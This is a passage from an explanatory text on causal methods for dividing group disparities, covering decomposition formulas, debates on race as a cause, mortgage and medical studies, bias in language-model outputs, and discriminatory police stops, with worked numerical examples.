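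They also discuss yellow shanks, a trait of certain chickens that requires both particular genes and a diet of yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees yellow shanks in only one and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer has only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds white corn, and concludes that the trait depends on diet. The biology is the same in both cases, but each farmer sees the effect of only the cause that varies within the flock. Similarly, a cause's contribution to a gap reflects only how that cause differs between the groups. If doctors found half of the cases in both groups, detection would contribute nothing to the gap, although half of the ill people would still be undiagnosed.

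### Counts that look like shares

*Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, 2026) reviewed 87 publications on AI systems for diagnosis and related clinical prediction, and classified each mechanism of bias they reported. Unrepresentative data and related problems made up 38% of the instances, algorithm design 21%, labels and annotation 19%, deployment and feedback 12%, and gaps in evaluation or reporting 10%. These percentages are shares of the reported instances, but because they add up to 100, they are easily mistaken for a division of causes.

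Alluhaibi warns that these figures show how often publications report each source, not how much of a disparity it causes. A large bias counts no more than a small one, as in the audit by Fawkes and colleagues. The figures also depend on what researchers looked for. Only seven of the 87 publications described monitoring a system's fairness after deployment, so most had little opportunity to observe feedback. Gaps in evaluation may only hide a disparity that has another cause.

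An experiment that the review cites comes closer to measuring contributions. Jackson, Yan and Malin changed the training data of a chest X-ray model and measured the racial difference in how often it missed disease. Oversampling based on the prevalence of disease reduced the difference by 74.7%, while adding synthetic data reduced it by 10.6%. Because two ways of altering the same model's data gave such different results, each figure is the effect of a specific intervention, not the share of the gap due to training data.

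### Can race or sex be a cause?

Calculating the contributions for the register involves changing only the true rate or the detection rate, not anyone's group. Many claims about disparities instead name race or sex itself as the cause. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) sets out a common definition, on which a person suffers direct racial discrimination only if others are treated better and the person's race causes the difference. American courts use a similar "but-for" test for sex, asking whether the employer would have acted differently if the employee's sex had been different.

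The statistician Paul Holland objected that race and sex cannot be causes. His principle, "no causation without manipulation", means that a cause must be something an experimenter could in principle give to a person or withhold. Coaching a student before an exam meets this condition, so it makes sense to ask what score the same student would have had without it. In Holland's view, saying that a student did well because she is a woman can mean only that women did better on average. In *Causation and Race* (2003), he still gave race a role in causal studies, as a variable that can change the size of another cause's effect. For example, researchers could ask whether opening a clinic raises detection more in one racial group than in another.

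Philosophers have presented the disagreement as three claims that cannot all be true: all causes are manipulable, race is a cause, and race is not manipulable. According to *Race, Causation, and Underdetermination*, some reject the first claim and adopt a broader idea of causation, while sceptics such as Holland reject the second.

In 2011, Jim Greiner and Donald Rubin offered a way around the problem by treating the cause as a decision-maker's perception of a person's race, rather than the race itself. An experimenter cannot change an applicant's race, but can change the race an employer perceives by putting a different name on the same résumé. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004), the National Research Council had already recognised the need for some reformulation of this kind, since researchers cannot assign race at random.

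Studying perceived group membership also narrows the question. For the register, an experiment that varied perceived membership could show whether doctors respond differently to identical symptoms. It would not measure the effect of having fewer clinics, or of any damp housing that made people ill before they saw a doctor. If the experiment found no effect, most explanations of the gap would therefore still be possible.

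Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that the difficulty would remain even if experimenters could manipulate race perfectly. (The title refers to a television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, wears make-up to pass as a White man.) Most scholars accept that racial categories are social constructions that slavery, segregation and other institutions built up over centuries. If so, race is more than skin colour or a name on a résumé. It also affects what other facts about a person mean, so one cannot change race and keep the rest of the person the same.

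Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the argument to perception in *What is perceived when race is perceived*, using the example of a prosecutor reading an arrest file. Brownsville, in Brooklyn, is a poor and largely Black neighbourhood. The files of a White man and a Black man arrested there differ in more than race, because the prosecutor may find the White man's presence surprising. An experimenter who varies race and keeps the neighbourhood the same has therefore not kept everything else the prosecutor perceives the same.

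Kohler-Hausmann accepts that résumé experiments can provide evidence of discrimination. In her view, they do so because people widely agree that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment, not because the experiments isolate the effect of race.

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, replies that both sides have assumed an effect of race must hold everything else equal, when that is only one option. Let y be a prosecutor's response to a file, let 1 and 0 stand for a Black and a White arrestee, and let v and v′ be the other contents of the two files. An effect of race is then

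y(1, v) − y(0, v′).

For the "all-else-equal effect", the other contents have the same distribution for both races, while for the "all-else-within-race effect" they differ by race as they do in society. A researcher can also study cases in between, holding some features equal and letting others differ by race.

These two effects can differ widely. Suppose a prosecutor ignores race but charges 60% of people arrested in Brownsville and 40% of those arrested on the wealthy Upper East Side. If 80% of Black arrestees and 20% of White arrestees come from Brownsville, and the rest from the Upper East Side, the prosecutor charges 56% of Black arrestees and 44% of White ones. The all-else-equal effect is zero, but the within-race effect is 12 percentage points.

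Leavitt found a similar divergence in real data from an experiment by Zárate and colleagues, in which Hispanic voters evaluated political candidates. The voters showed no detectable preference for Hispanic candidates when other traits were held equal, but a clear preference when those traits varied with ethnicity. The same randomised experiment supports both estimates, so better data would not remove the disagreement between them.

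The reply counters the claim that experiments cannot study race as a social category. It assumes that actual or presumed descent determines who belongs to a category, so a White man arrested in Brownsville is still White, however unusual his file. It does not show which effect should be called discrimination. Leavitt treats that choice as substantive, much like the choice of which group's values to use on the register.

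Other replies try to make the causal claim more precise. Woodward (2026), in *Race as a Cause*, suggests that causal claims about a property nobody can manipulate are often unclear, and that a clearer claim can often replace them. For instance, "Race causes poverty" could become a claim about how Black families' wealth would change if lenders stopped refusing them mortgages. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* aims to explain why causal talk about race makes sense in some cases and creates problems in others, without giving up well-designed experiments on discrimination. *Causal agnosticism about race* defends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, and separates that question from whether scientists have good methodological reasons to treat it as one.

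Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, would still treat race and sex as causes, using hypothetical comparisons such as what would have happened if a man had been a woman. They admit it is unclear whether his clothes and hairstyle should change too, but point out that ordinary variables have the same problem. For example, some research finds that interdisciplinary papers get fewer or more citations than others, but a paper can hardly be made more interdisciplinary without changing its topic or analysis.

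Woodward's approach is the most useful for dividing up a gap, because researchers can ask what a change would do to the gap without deciding whether group membership is a cause. For example, they can ask what would happen to the gap if an authority improved clinics, repaired housing or changed how doctors respond to symptoms. Whether group membership is a cause matters more in court, where the law may require a finding that an employer acted because of race.

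### Which pathways count as bias

Knowing exactly how much a cause contributes to a gap does not establish that anything unfair has happened. Traag and Waltman define a bias as an unjustified direct causal effect, and say that one cannot tell from data whether an effect is justified. They use "disparity" only for a direct or indirect causal effect that includes such a bias, whereas the word usually means any difference between groups.

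Traag and Waltman apply their definitions to an American legal case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high-school diploma, which applicants of some races were less likely to have, and the court ruled that business needs did not justify the requirement. Under these definitions, the company had a diploma bias that produced a racial disparity in hiring. If the job had needed a diploma, the requirement would not have been a bias, even with the same effect on who was hired, but unfair schooling could still have made the outcome unfair.

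Whether an effect counts as "direct" under this definition depends on how much detail the causal graph contains. On the register, an arrow from group to detection looks like a direct effect. If the analyst adds a node for the number of clinics, the arrow may split into one from group to clinics and another from clinics to detection. The bias then lies in where the authority put the clinics, not in how doctors treat their patients. The added detail helps identify who is responsible, but it can also change which effects qualify as biases.

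Traag and Waltman treat the size of an effect and whether it is justified as separate questions. Kohler-Hausmann doubts that they can be separated for discrimination. She calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", meaning that the word both describes an action and condemns it, as "cowardly" does. Choosing which variables to control for involves a view about which grounds for a decision are fair. Comparing only applicants with the same diplomas, for example, would have hidden the problem in *Griggs*. In the invented prosecutor case, the 12-point effect is discrimination only if the place of arrest is a bad reason to charge someone or the prosecutor uses it in an objectionable way.

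Her argument shows that moral judgement enters before the analysis as well as after it. But once a researcher has chosen a comparison, people with different moral views can still agree on the result. In the register example, they can agree that lowering group 2's true rate to group 1's would narrow the gap by 4 points. Whether those points reflect historical bias depends on why group 2 is sicker.

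The difference in detection is measurement bias, but whether it is also unfair depends on the reason for it. An authority might screen group 2 more intensively because that group has more disease, believing this is the best use of a limited budget. Someone would then have to judge whether that is an acceptable reason for leaving 88 of group 1's 128 ill people undiagnosed.

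## How far can causal decomposition divide a gap?

In the health register example, researchers knew how many people were ill and how many of them doctors had identified. Most datasets contain less information. A file of loan applications may list each applicant's debts and the lender's decision, but not how the debts affected that decision. A *decomposition* divides the gap in such a file into parts that add up to the whole. The oldest method needs only averages and regression lines. Newer methods give the parts a causal meaning, but they rely on assumptions that researchers cannot confirm from the file.

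### The Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder formula

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the basic decomposition method in 1955, and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a regression version in 1973. The method separates group differences in how common a characteristic is from group differences in how strongly it is associated with the outcome, which economists call its return.

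Suppose a lender's file on two groups records only whether each applicant has high debts.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with high debts | 20% | 50% |
| Denial rate, low debts | 5% | 10% |
| Denial rate, high debts | 20% | 30% |
| Overall denial rate | 8% | 20% |

Let X be 1 for high debts and 0 for low debts. The denial rate in each group is α + βX, where α is the rate for low debts and β is the increase for high debts. With bars for averages, the gap is

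Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀ = β₀(X̄₁ − X̄₀) + [(α₁ − α₀) + (β₁ − β₀)X̄₁].

The first term is the "explained" part, which comes from group 1's higher debts and here equals 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 points. The bracket is the "unexplained" part, 5 + 5 × 0.5 = 7.5 points. If the first term uses group 1's β instead, each part is 6 points, because the split again depends on which group's values serve as the standard.

The unexplained part can include the effects of factors missing from the data, so it does not measure discrimination. Suppose the lender also considers missed payments, which the file omits, and applies one rule to everybody. Among people with low debts, it denies 4% of those with no missed payments and 24% of those with some. Among people with high debts, it denies 15% and 65%, respectively. In group 0, 5% of low-debt and 10% of high-debt applicants have missed payments, while in group 1, 30% do at both debt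 levels. These numbers reproduce the table exactly, even though the lender ignores group membership.

Opposite influences can also cancel here, as on the register. If group 1 had fewer missed payments than group 0, a lender could discriminate against group 1 and still leave no unexplained gap.

The explained part of the gap may still reflect bias. Group 1 may have higher debts because earlier lenders charged it higher interest, in which case the 4.5 points reflect historical bias. Chicago Booth reported that the journalist Michael Hobbes responded to two studies that controlled for applicants' credit scores and leverage by mocking the idea that racism vanishes "once you remove the influence of all of the other racist systems".

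### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

What a regression result means depends on the assumed causal graph. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* describes two readings of the racial difference that remains after adjusting for socioeconomic position. The remaining difference is the effect of race with that confounding removed if socioeconomic position is a confounder, but only the part of the effect that doesn't pass through socioeconomic position if it is a mediator. Which reading applies can depend on when position is measured, since a family's position at a child's birth may reflect earlier history, while race could have affected a person's adult income over many years.

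Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, uses a formula that keeps these routes apart. Let A be the group, M the mediators and Y the outcome. M(0) stands for the mediators a person would have as a member of group 0. Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome the person would have with those mediators if group membership were otherwise 1. With E for an average, and signs chosen so that the parts add up, the gap is the sum of

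direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0)) | A = 0] − E[Y(0, M(0)) | A = 0],

indirect effect = E[Y(1, M(1)) | A = 0] − E[Y(1, M(0)) | A = 0],

spurious effect = E[Y(1, M(1)) | A = 1] − E[Y(1, M(1)) | A = 0].

The calculation starts with group 0 unchanged. It first switches the direct route to match group 1, then the mediators, and finally the background characteristics, such as age, that are correlated with group membership but not caused by it.

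Plečko applied this decomposition to a 2023 survey of American adults, comparing the diabetes rate among Black and Hispanic respondents with the rate among White respondents. The direct effect was 5.7 percentage points. The indirect effect, through education, income, body mass index and exercise, was another 2.7 points. The spurious effect was −5.2 points, mainly because the minority respondents were younger. The three add up to a gap of only 3.2 points, so comparing raw rates would hide most of the difference between people of the same age.

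As on the register, the direct effect includes any route the graph leaves out, such as diet, access to doctors or unequal diagnosis. Plečko's appendix labels these estimates "real-world discrimination", but a residual of this kind cannot establish discrimination.

Nobody can observe Y(1, M(0)), because it combines a person's situation in one group with the same person's mediators in the other. The formula replaces it with quantities from the data:

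E[Y(a, M(a′)) | A = a″] = Σ E[Y | a, c, m] × P(m | a′, c) × P(c | a″).

The sum runs over all values c of the background characteristics and m of the mediators. The lender's file has no background characteristics, so only the sum over m remains. Applying group 1's denial rates to group 0's debts gives 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. The direct effect is 14 − 8 = 6 points, and the indirect effect is 20 − 14 = 6 points. One version of the older formula gives the same figures, but they can be read as causal effects only under the assumptions.

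*Associations of COVID-19 Hospitalizations, ICU Admissions, and Mortality*, a study of Black and White patients in Louisiana, lists four such assumptions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. Researchers must control for confounding between group and outcome, between mediator and outcome, and between group and mediator, and group membership must not affect any confounder of the mediator and the outcome. This last condition was hard to satisfy in the Louisiana study, because a long history of racial division may have introduced other factors. In lending, neighbourhood is a likely example of a confounder that group membership affects. Segregation affects where people live, and a neighbourhood can affect both a family's debts and the value a lender puts on their house. Even with perfect data on neighbourhoods, researchers generally could not identify the direct and indirect effects defined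 above.

### Interventions on mediators

In 2014 VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson proposed asking instead how much of a racial disparity would remain if racial groups had the same distribution of socioeconomic status. This involves changing socioeconomic status but not race, so it avoids both the unobservable combination and the dispute over whether race can be a cause.

For the lender, the corresponding intervention would lower the share of group 1 with high debts from 50% to 20%. The group's denial rate would fall from 20% to 14%, closing 6 points of the 12-point gap. This still assumes that debts affect the lender's decisions as strongly as they appear to in the table. If many people with high debts also have unstable jobs, and the lender turns them down because of their jobs, reducing their debts would close less than 6 points.

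*Causal decomposition analysis*, which the epidemiologist John Jackson introduced in 2021, develops this idea. In *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications*, Jackson, Chang and colleagues (2026) illustrate it by asking how much the racial disparity in uncontrolled high blood pressure would shrink if doctors stepped up treatment equally often for Black and White patients.

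Researchers must first say which differences between patients are "allowable", meaning fair. In this study, age and sex are allowable in the outcome, so the study measures the disparity between Black and White patients with the same age and sex distribution. Current blood pressure, diabetes, kidney disease and other clinical facts are allowable reasons for treating patients differently. Insurance, the number of earlier visits and neighbourhood deprivation are not allowable, and the analysis uses them only to control for confounding.

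These choices change the size of the gap as well as how it is divided. If debts are an allowable reason for denial, the lender's disparity is 7.5 points when both groups have group 1's debts. If debts are not allowable, the disparity is the full 12 points.

The intervention gives each Black patient a treatment decision drawn at random from those that doctors made for White patients with the same allowable characteristics. In a linear model, the resulting change in the Black patients' average outcome is

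β × (treatment rate of comparable White patients − treatment rate of Black patients),

where β is the effect of treatment on the outcome among Black patients. This has the same form as a term in the older decomposition, but β must now be a causal effect, and the treatment rates must come from patients who are alike in the allowable respects.

Jackson and colleagues state six assumptions. Two concern overlap: both groups must include people of each relevant age and sex, and each clinical profile among the Black patients must also occur among the White patients. Taking part in the imagined study must not change anyone's outcome, and a treatment must work the same way whether a doctor chose it or the intervention assigned it. Among Black patients with each recorded profile, some must receive each treatment the intervention could assign. Finally, no unrecorded variable may affect both treatment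 and later blood pressure. This last assumption would fail if, for example, doctors more often raised the dose for patients who took their pills reliably.

The data cover 79,898 visits by 25,287 patients in the Johns Hopkins primary care system from 2018 to 2022. Doctors stepped up treatment 1.9 percentage points less often for Black patients than for White patients. About six months later, 53% of Black patients and 48% of White patients had uncontrolled blood pressure, an adjusted disparity of 5.5 points. Equalising treatment decisions would have reduced that disparity by a negligible amount. Even if every extra treatment had succeeded, treating 1.9 more of every 100 Black patients would have closed only about 1.9 of the 5.5 points. The result reflects the similar rates at which doctors in this system prescribed drugs to the two groups, and does not mean that the drugs are ineffective.

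The 2026 paper mainly contributes an estimation method. The records don't contain the population the intervention would create, in which Black patients keep their own insurance and neighbourhoods but treatment no longer depends on either. Many earlier estimators needed a correct model of how treatment or the other variables were distributed. Jackson and colleagues avoid this with an artificial "bridge" sample. One version copies the White patients' records, keeps their treatment and clinical details, and replaces their insurance and neighbourhood data with values that occur among Black patients. The researchers then average predicted outcomes over this sample.

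The most robust version of this method has three regression steps, and each step works if either its regression model or its weights are correct, so eight combinations of correct models and weights give the right answer in large samples. This version performed best overall among the robust estimators in simulations with 500 and 5,000 patients. Its robustness protects against errors in the models, but not against unrecorded variables.

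### Discrimination in earlier decisions

Economists usually define discrimination as treating people differently when they look the same to a decision-maker. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, argue that this definition misses discrimination already present in what the decision-maker sees. They illustrate this with three imaginary economists who study whether doctors recommend cancer screening equally often to Black and White patients.

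One economist gives the doctors identical patient files and finds slight discrimination against White patients. Another has patients tell identical histories to the nurses who write the files, and finds that Black patients receive slightly fewer recommendations because the nurses describe White patients' histories in more serious terms. A third compares patients who have the same true cancer status and finds a large disadvantage for Black patients, who are less likely to know their family history because their relatives saw doctors less often. All three can be right because each compares patients who are equal in a different respect.

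Bohren and colleagues therefore ask researchers to choose a starting point and a set of decisions that follow it. *Total discrimination* is the difference in treatment between people who were equally qualified at the starting point. *Direct discrimination* is the part that arises when the final decision-maker treats people with identical files differently. *Systemic discrimination* is the rest, which comes from discrimination in the earlier decisions. Disparities that arose before the starting point count as neither direct nor systemic. In a study that begins with job applications, for example, this excludes disparities from schooling.

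They tested the idea by sending fictitious applications to American automotive firms, with distinctively Black or White names and either no work experience or one previous job. Among inexperienced applicants, 25.6% of those with White names and 13.2% of those with Black names received a callback. Among experienced applicants, the figures were 31% and 27%. A study of experienced applicants alone would have found a gap of only 4 percentage points and missed the earlier barrier to gaining experience.

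The applicants were fictitious and never held jobs, so Bohren and colleagues had to calculate how callbacks would turn into experience. They counted local job openings (the median was eight) and surveyed 107 hiring managers. The managers expected 55% of callbacks to inexperienced applicants to end in an offer, and 71% of callbacks to experienced ones. At the median number of openings, the researchers attributed nearly half of the total discrimination in the later round to systemic discrimination.

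A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Suppose everyone applies for eight jobs, and each application succeeds or fails independently. About 70% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants then gain experience. In the next round, each application has about a 19.7% chance of an offer for White applicants and 12.7% for Black applicants, a gap of 7 percentage points. Between 2 and 3 of those points are systemic, depending on whether the calculation uses employers' response to experience among White or Black applicants. The systemic share therefore depends on a model of the job market as well as on the experiment. It is largest with a moderate number of openings, because hardly anyone gains experience when there are very few and almost everyone does when there are very many.

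Another of their experiments measured systemic discrimination without such a model. A language model wrote recommendation letters for fictitious applicants to science and engineering jobs, using the same CVs with male or female names. The letters for men and women differed, for instance in how much they stressed leadership and independence. Then 296 hiring managers rated three kinds of application: a man with a letter written for a man, a woman with that same letter with the name and pronouns changed, and a woman with a letter written for a woman.

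Managers said they were less likely to hire women with women's letters than men, by 0.286 standard deviations. They rated women with men's letters about the same as men, so nearly all of the discrimination was systemic, meaning that it came through the letters. Random assignment makes this comparison convincing, but because a language model wrote the letters, the experiment does not show how much real letters contribute to gender gaps in hiring.

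### Mortgage denials in New York

Researchers who study real lending decisions usually cannot assign applicants' finances at random. *Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) analysed 89,465 applications for home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022, using the records that US lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Lenders denied 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of White applicants, a raw gap of 7.5 percentage points. Using a random sample of 30,000 applications and adjusting for the income and racial make-up of each census tract, Rajamanickam estimated a gap of 7.9 points, of which 1.9 were direct and 6.1 indirect (the two parts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

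The direct part is the gap that would remain if Black applicants had the same distribution of financial profiles as White applicants. The indirect part is how much Black applicants' denial rate would fall with that change. Rajamanickam attributed 2.4 percentage points of the indirect part to debt-to-income ratios, 1.6 to credit scores, 1.4 to income and 0.7 to loan-to-value ratios.

The public records contain no credit scores, so the study had to impute them. For approved loans it used the interest rate, and for denied applications it used the lender's stated reason for denial. The imputed score is supposed to help explain the lender's decision, but for denied applicants it is derived from that decision.

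As an extreme example, suppose 100 Black and 100 White applicants have identical credit, and a lender denies 20 of the Black applicants and 10 of the White ones, with the difference due purely to race. The lender gives "credit history" as the reason for every denial. If the analyst records a low credit score for everyone who was denied and a high score for everyone else, then every low scorer of either race was denied and no high scorer was. The decomposition will report a direct effect of zero and an indirect effect of 10 percentage points, although the whole gap is direct discrimination.

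Using interest rates to impute credit scores also causes problems. If lenders charge Black borrowers more than White borrowers with the same credit, the imputed scores will make the Black borrowers look less creditworthy than they are. Rates also depend on when someone takes out a loan, and US mortgage rates roughly doubled during 2022. Rajamanickam describes the imputation as adding classical measurement error, which is unrelated to the outcome and would probably make the indirect effect look too small. But part of this error comes directly from the outcome.

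The example of the invented lender shows how other faults in the data can move points of the gap from one part to another. The direct part again compares the groups at group 0's debt levels.

| Situation | Gap | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every would-be borrower applies, and all debts are correct | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Half of group 1's high-debt borrowers do not apply | 8.7 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Group 1's borrowers with unstable jobs do not apply | 8 | 2 | 6 |
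| One in five debt records is wrong | 12 | 9.8 | 2.2 |

The indirect part shrinks when people don't apply because of their debts, which the file records, and the direct part shrinks when they don't apply because of something the file omits. In the third row, group 1's applicants have unusually stable jobs, so the lender denies only 6% of those with low debts and 26% of those with high debts. Because the file doesn't record job stability, the lender appears to discriminate less.

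In the last row, the file records the wrong debt level for a random fifth of applicants in each group. The groups' recorded debts then differ by 18 percentage points instead of 30, and the recorded level predicts the denial rate less well. The total gap stays the same, but 3.8 points move from the indirect part to the direct part.

The New York data include only applications that ended in a loan or a denial, so they leave out applicants who withdrew and people who never applied, perhaps because they expected a refusal. Depending on who these people were, the estimate of either part of the gap could be too large or too small for the whole group who wanted a mortgage.

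Unrecorded wealth is another difficulty. Rajamanickam says that the method works even if unmeasured variables affect both applicants' finances and the lender's decision, but the proof does not support this. It uses the denial rate of people who have a certain debt ratio as the rate that all applicants of the same race would have at that ratio. This is valid only if people of the same race and census tract who have different debt ratios are otherwise alike. Family wealth can violate this condition, because it can help someone make a larger down payment and also reassure the lender about cash reserves.

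Rajamanickam calls the 1.9 points a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination. That claim is based on a comparison of two definitions of a direct effect, which does not account for unrecorded variables or errors in the credit scores. Even without those problems, the confidence interval of 0.1 to 3.6 points nearly reaches zero. By the study's calculation, an unmeasured variable could explain away the estimate if it were associated with both race and denial by a risk ratio of 1.68.

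The study attributes the indirect part of the gap to "structural inequality", but the mortgage records show only that Black applicants had higher debts and lower incomes, not how those differences arose. The most secure finding is that lenders' decisions are closely associated with financial differences between the groups. It is much less certain how much of the gap would remain between applicants with equal finances.

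### Comparing a language model with the world

Plečko extended the decomposition to language models. A conventional credit model predicts an outcome from facts about real people. A language model can also invent the facts, so it may misrepresent how race relates to education and income, as well as how all three relate to the outcome.

The method replaces real data with the model's output in three stages. For marijuana use, the first stage takes survey respondents' race, age, sex, education and income, and prompts the language model to write a short story about each person that says whether they use the drug monthly. In the second stage, the model also supplies education and income, and in the third it supplies everything. A separate language model extracts the answers from the stories, and its answers matched a human reader's in 96.4% of the clear cases that Plečko checked.

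Each stage yields a direct, an indirect and a spurious effect to compare with those in the survey. The difference between the model's gap and the real one is therefore the sum of the changes in these three effects. Each change divides into three parts, which come from replacing first the outcome, then the mediators, and then the background characteristics.

Plečko tested ten open-weight models, with about 4 to 70 billion parameters, on marijuana use, diabetes and income, which gave 27 effects per model. Depending on the model, 15% to 44% of the effects were in the same direction as the real effects but larger, and 7% to 44% were in the opposite direction. Models from the same developer were no more alike in these errors than expected by chance, although the test may have been too weak to detect a resemblance.

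Two models illustrate what a comparison of overall gaps would miss:

| Effect, in percentage points | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana use, survey | −3.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Marijuana use, Gemma 3 27B | 4.3 | −0.4 | 6.7 |
| Diabetes, survey | 5.7 | 2.7 | −5.2 |
| Diabetes, Qwen 3.5 27B | −1.8 | −6.3 | −1.6 |

Positive numbers mean higher rates among Black and Hispanic people. In the survey, they used marijuana less than White people of the same age, sex, education and income. In Gemma's stories, where the model chose education, income and marijuana use, they used it more than comparable White people. Qwen generated all the characteristics. In its data, both the direct and the indirect routes made diabetes less common among Black and Hispanic people, whereas the survey shows the opposite.

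The percentages of enlarged and reversed effects are less reliable than these examples. Three of the nine real-world effects are so close to zero that their confidence intervals include it. One is the indirect effect on marijuana use, which is 0.2 ± 0.7 points. A model can appear to reverse or enlarge such effects by chance, and these three make up a third of each model's comparisons.

The survey estimates also depend on the causal graph and on there being no unmeasured confounding. The model's direct effect is easier to establish in the first stage, because a researcher can change only the race in the prompt and compare the stories. This test would show how the model responds to race, but the researcher would still need a sound estimate for the real population to tell whether the model exaggerates a real difference.

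## What can be learned when a biased decision determined who is in the data?

Mortgage records leave out people who never applied. The gap in police records is harder to deal with, because the officers a researcher wants to study also decide who enters the data. If race affects whom they stop, comparing the people they stopped can understate discrimination in what happens after the stop, or even make it appear to run in the opposite direction.

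### How biased stops can hide biased force

Suppose officers see 2,000 white and 2,000 minority civilians in a year. In each group, half of the encounters are low-threat and half are high-threat. Officers stop every minority civilian they see, but they stop white civilians only in high-threat encounters. After a stop, they use force more readily against minority civilians at both levels of threat.

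| | White | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Force if stopped, low threat | 10% | 15% |
| Force if stopped, high threat | 30% | 35% |
| Low-threat stops | 0 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| High-threat stops | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Recorded uses of force | 300 | 500 |
| Recorded force rate | 30% | 25% |

Officers seem harsher towards white civilians in the records because race and threat both affect who is stopped, which makes the stop a collider. Every white civilian on file was high-threat, while half of the minority civilians were not. Adding a column for threat would allow a comparison of 35% with 30% at high threat, but not a comparison at low threat, because the file contains no low-threat white civilians.

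The true amount of discrimination depends on which people we ask about and when we imagine their race being different.

| Comparison | Extra force against minority civilians (points) |
|---|---|
| Recorded stops, as they stand | −5 |
| Everyone stopped, race changed after the stop | 5 |
| Everyone stopped, race changed before the stop | 8.3 |
| Minority civilians stopped, race changed before the stop | 10 |
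| All encounters, race changed before the stop | 10 |

If the 2,000 minority civilians had been white, officers would not have stopped the 1,000 low-threat ones and would have used force 300 times instead of 500. Of the 200 extra uses of force, 150 occurred in stops that officers would not have made if the civilian had been white. The other 50 occurred because officers were more willing to use force against minority civilians in stops they would have made anyway.

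### A correction for discriminatory stops

The problem became prominent through Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*. Their causal graph has three routes:

race → stop → force

race → force

stop ← officer's suspicion → force.

Police files rarely record suspicion. The "treatment" is replacing the civilian in an encounter with one of a different race, while keeping the place, time and criminal activity the same.

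Each encounter belongs to one of four types. Police would stop the civilian regardless of race, only if the civilian were a minority, only if the civilian were white, or never. Recorded stops of minority civilians include the first two types. Nobody can tell which type a particular stop belongs to, because that depends on what the officer would have done if the civilian had been of another race.

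Knox and colleagues make four assumptions. The first is that police use no force without a stop and record every stop. The second is that they never stop a white civilian where they would have let a minority civilian pass. This assumption would fail if, for example, officers stopped white people in a Black neighbourhood on suspicion of buying drugs, but dropping drug-related stops changed the results little. The third is that force is at least as likely in encounters where police would stop a civilian of any race as in those where they would stop only a minority civilian.

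The fourth and most demanding assumption is that race is as good as random among encounters with the same recorded circumstances. It would fail if police patrolled minority neighbourhoods more heavily and the analyst did not adjust for neighbourhood. Researchers cannot test it without data on people whom police did not stop. But to measure the effect of race from before the stop onward, an ordinary comparison of recorded stops must make this assumption and also assume that no stops were discriminatory.

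Let ρ be the share of minority stops that police would not have made if the civilian had been white. Under the four assumptions,

effect among minority stops = recorded difference + ρ × white force rate.

In the example, ρ is 0.5, so the effect is −5 + 0.5 × 30 = 10 points. The correction is needed because half of the minority civilians on file would have faced no force if they had been white, but comparing the recorded rates assigns them the white rate of 30%.

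Even if we know ρ, we can find only a range for the effect among everyone stopped. We would also need to know how often the stopped white civilians would have faced force as minorities, and the records do not separate the two types of minority stop. If force was equally common in both types, that rate is 25%. If all of it occurred in stops that police would have made anyway, the rate is 50%. The effect among everyone stopped therefore lies between 5 and 13.3 points, which includes the true value of 8.3. These bounds are *sharp*, meaning that the data and assumptions cannot narrow them further.

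### What drives the New York result

Knox and colleagues applied the correction to about 5 million pedestrian stops in New York City from 2003 to 2013, building on an analysis by the economist Roland Fryer. The correction raises the estimated number of Black and Hispanic civilians whom police handcuffed because of their race from about 10,000 to about 56,000. For force of any kind, the estimated number of discriminatory incidents rises from about 75,000 to 307,000, or from 10% to 39% of all recorded force against these groups.

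The increase depends on ρ, which they set at 0.32. The stop records put almost no limit on ρ, since any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1 could have produced them. Because the formula is linear, each percentage point of ρ adds about 7,000 discriminatory uses of force. With a ρ of 0.16, the total would be about 191,000, or 24% of the uses of force.

The value of 0.32 comes from a 2007 study by Gelman, Fagan and Kiss, who compared stops in 1998 and 1999 with each group's arrests in the previous year, by precinct and type of crime. Knox and colleagues calculated that those arrests could not account for 32% of the stops of Black civilians. They consider this estimate conservative because discrimination may have inflated the arrests too. But it could be too high if officers acted on legitimate grounds for suspicion that arrest counts do not reflect.

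A second study, by Goel, Rao and Shroff, found that stops produced evidence of the suspected crime 3.8% of the time for white civilians and 2.5% for similar Black civilians. If discriminatory stops never produced evidence and the others did so at the rate for white civilians, 34% of the stops of Black civilians would be discriminatory. If some discriminatory stops did produce evidence, the share would be higher. Knox and colleagues cite the closeness of 32% and 34% as support, although 34% is a minimum and 32% is below it.

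The 39% also reflects both whom officers stop and how they behave after a stop. It includes all force in stops that would not have happened to a white civilian, even if the officer would have treated anyone else in that stop the same way.

Better data could replace the assumed ρ. Knox and colleagues propose using highway cameras to record a random sample of passing cars, then matching number plates to police records. Researchers would see roughly what officers saw before deciding whom to stop, and could count the drivers who were not stopped. In the example, knowing that police stopped every minority civilian and half of the white civilians would let researchers calculate the effect across all encounters: 25% × 1 − 30% × 0.5 = 10 points.

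### Discrimination at the second decision

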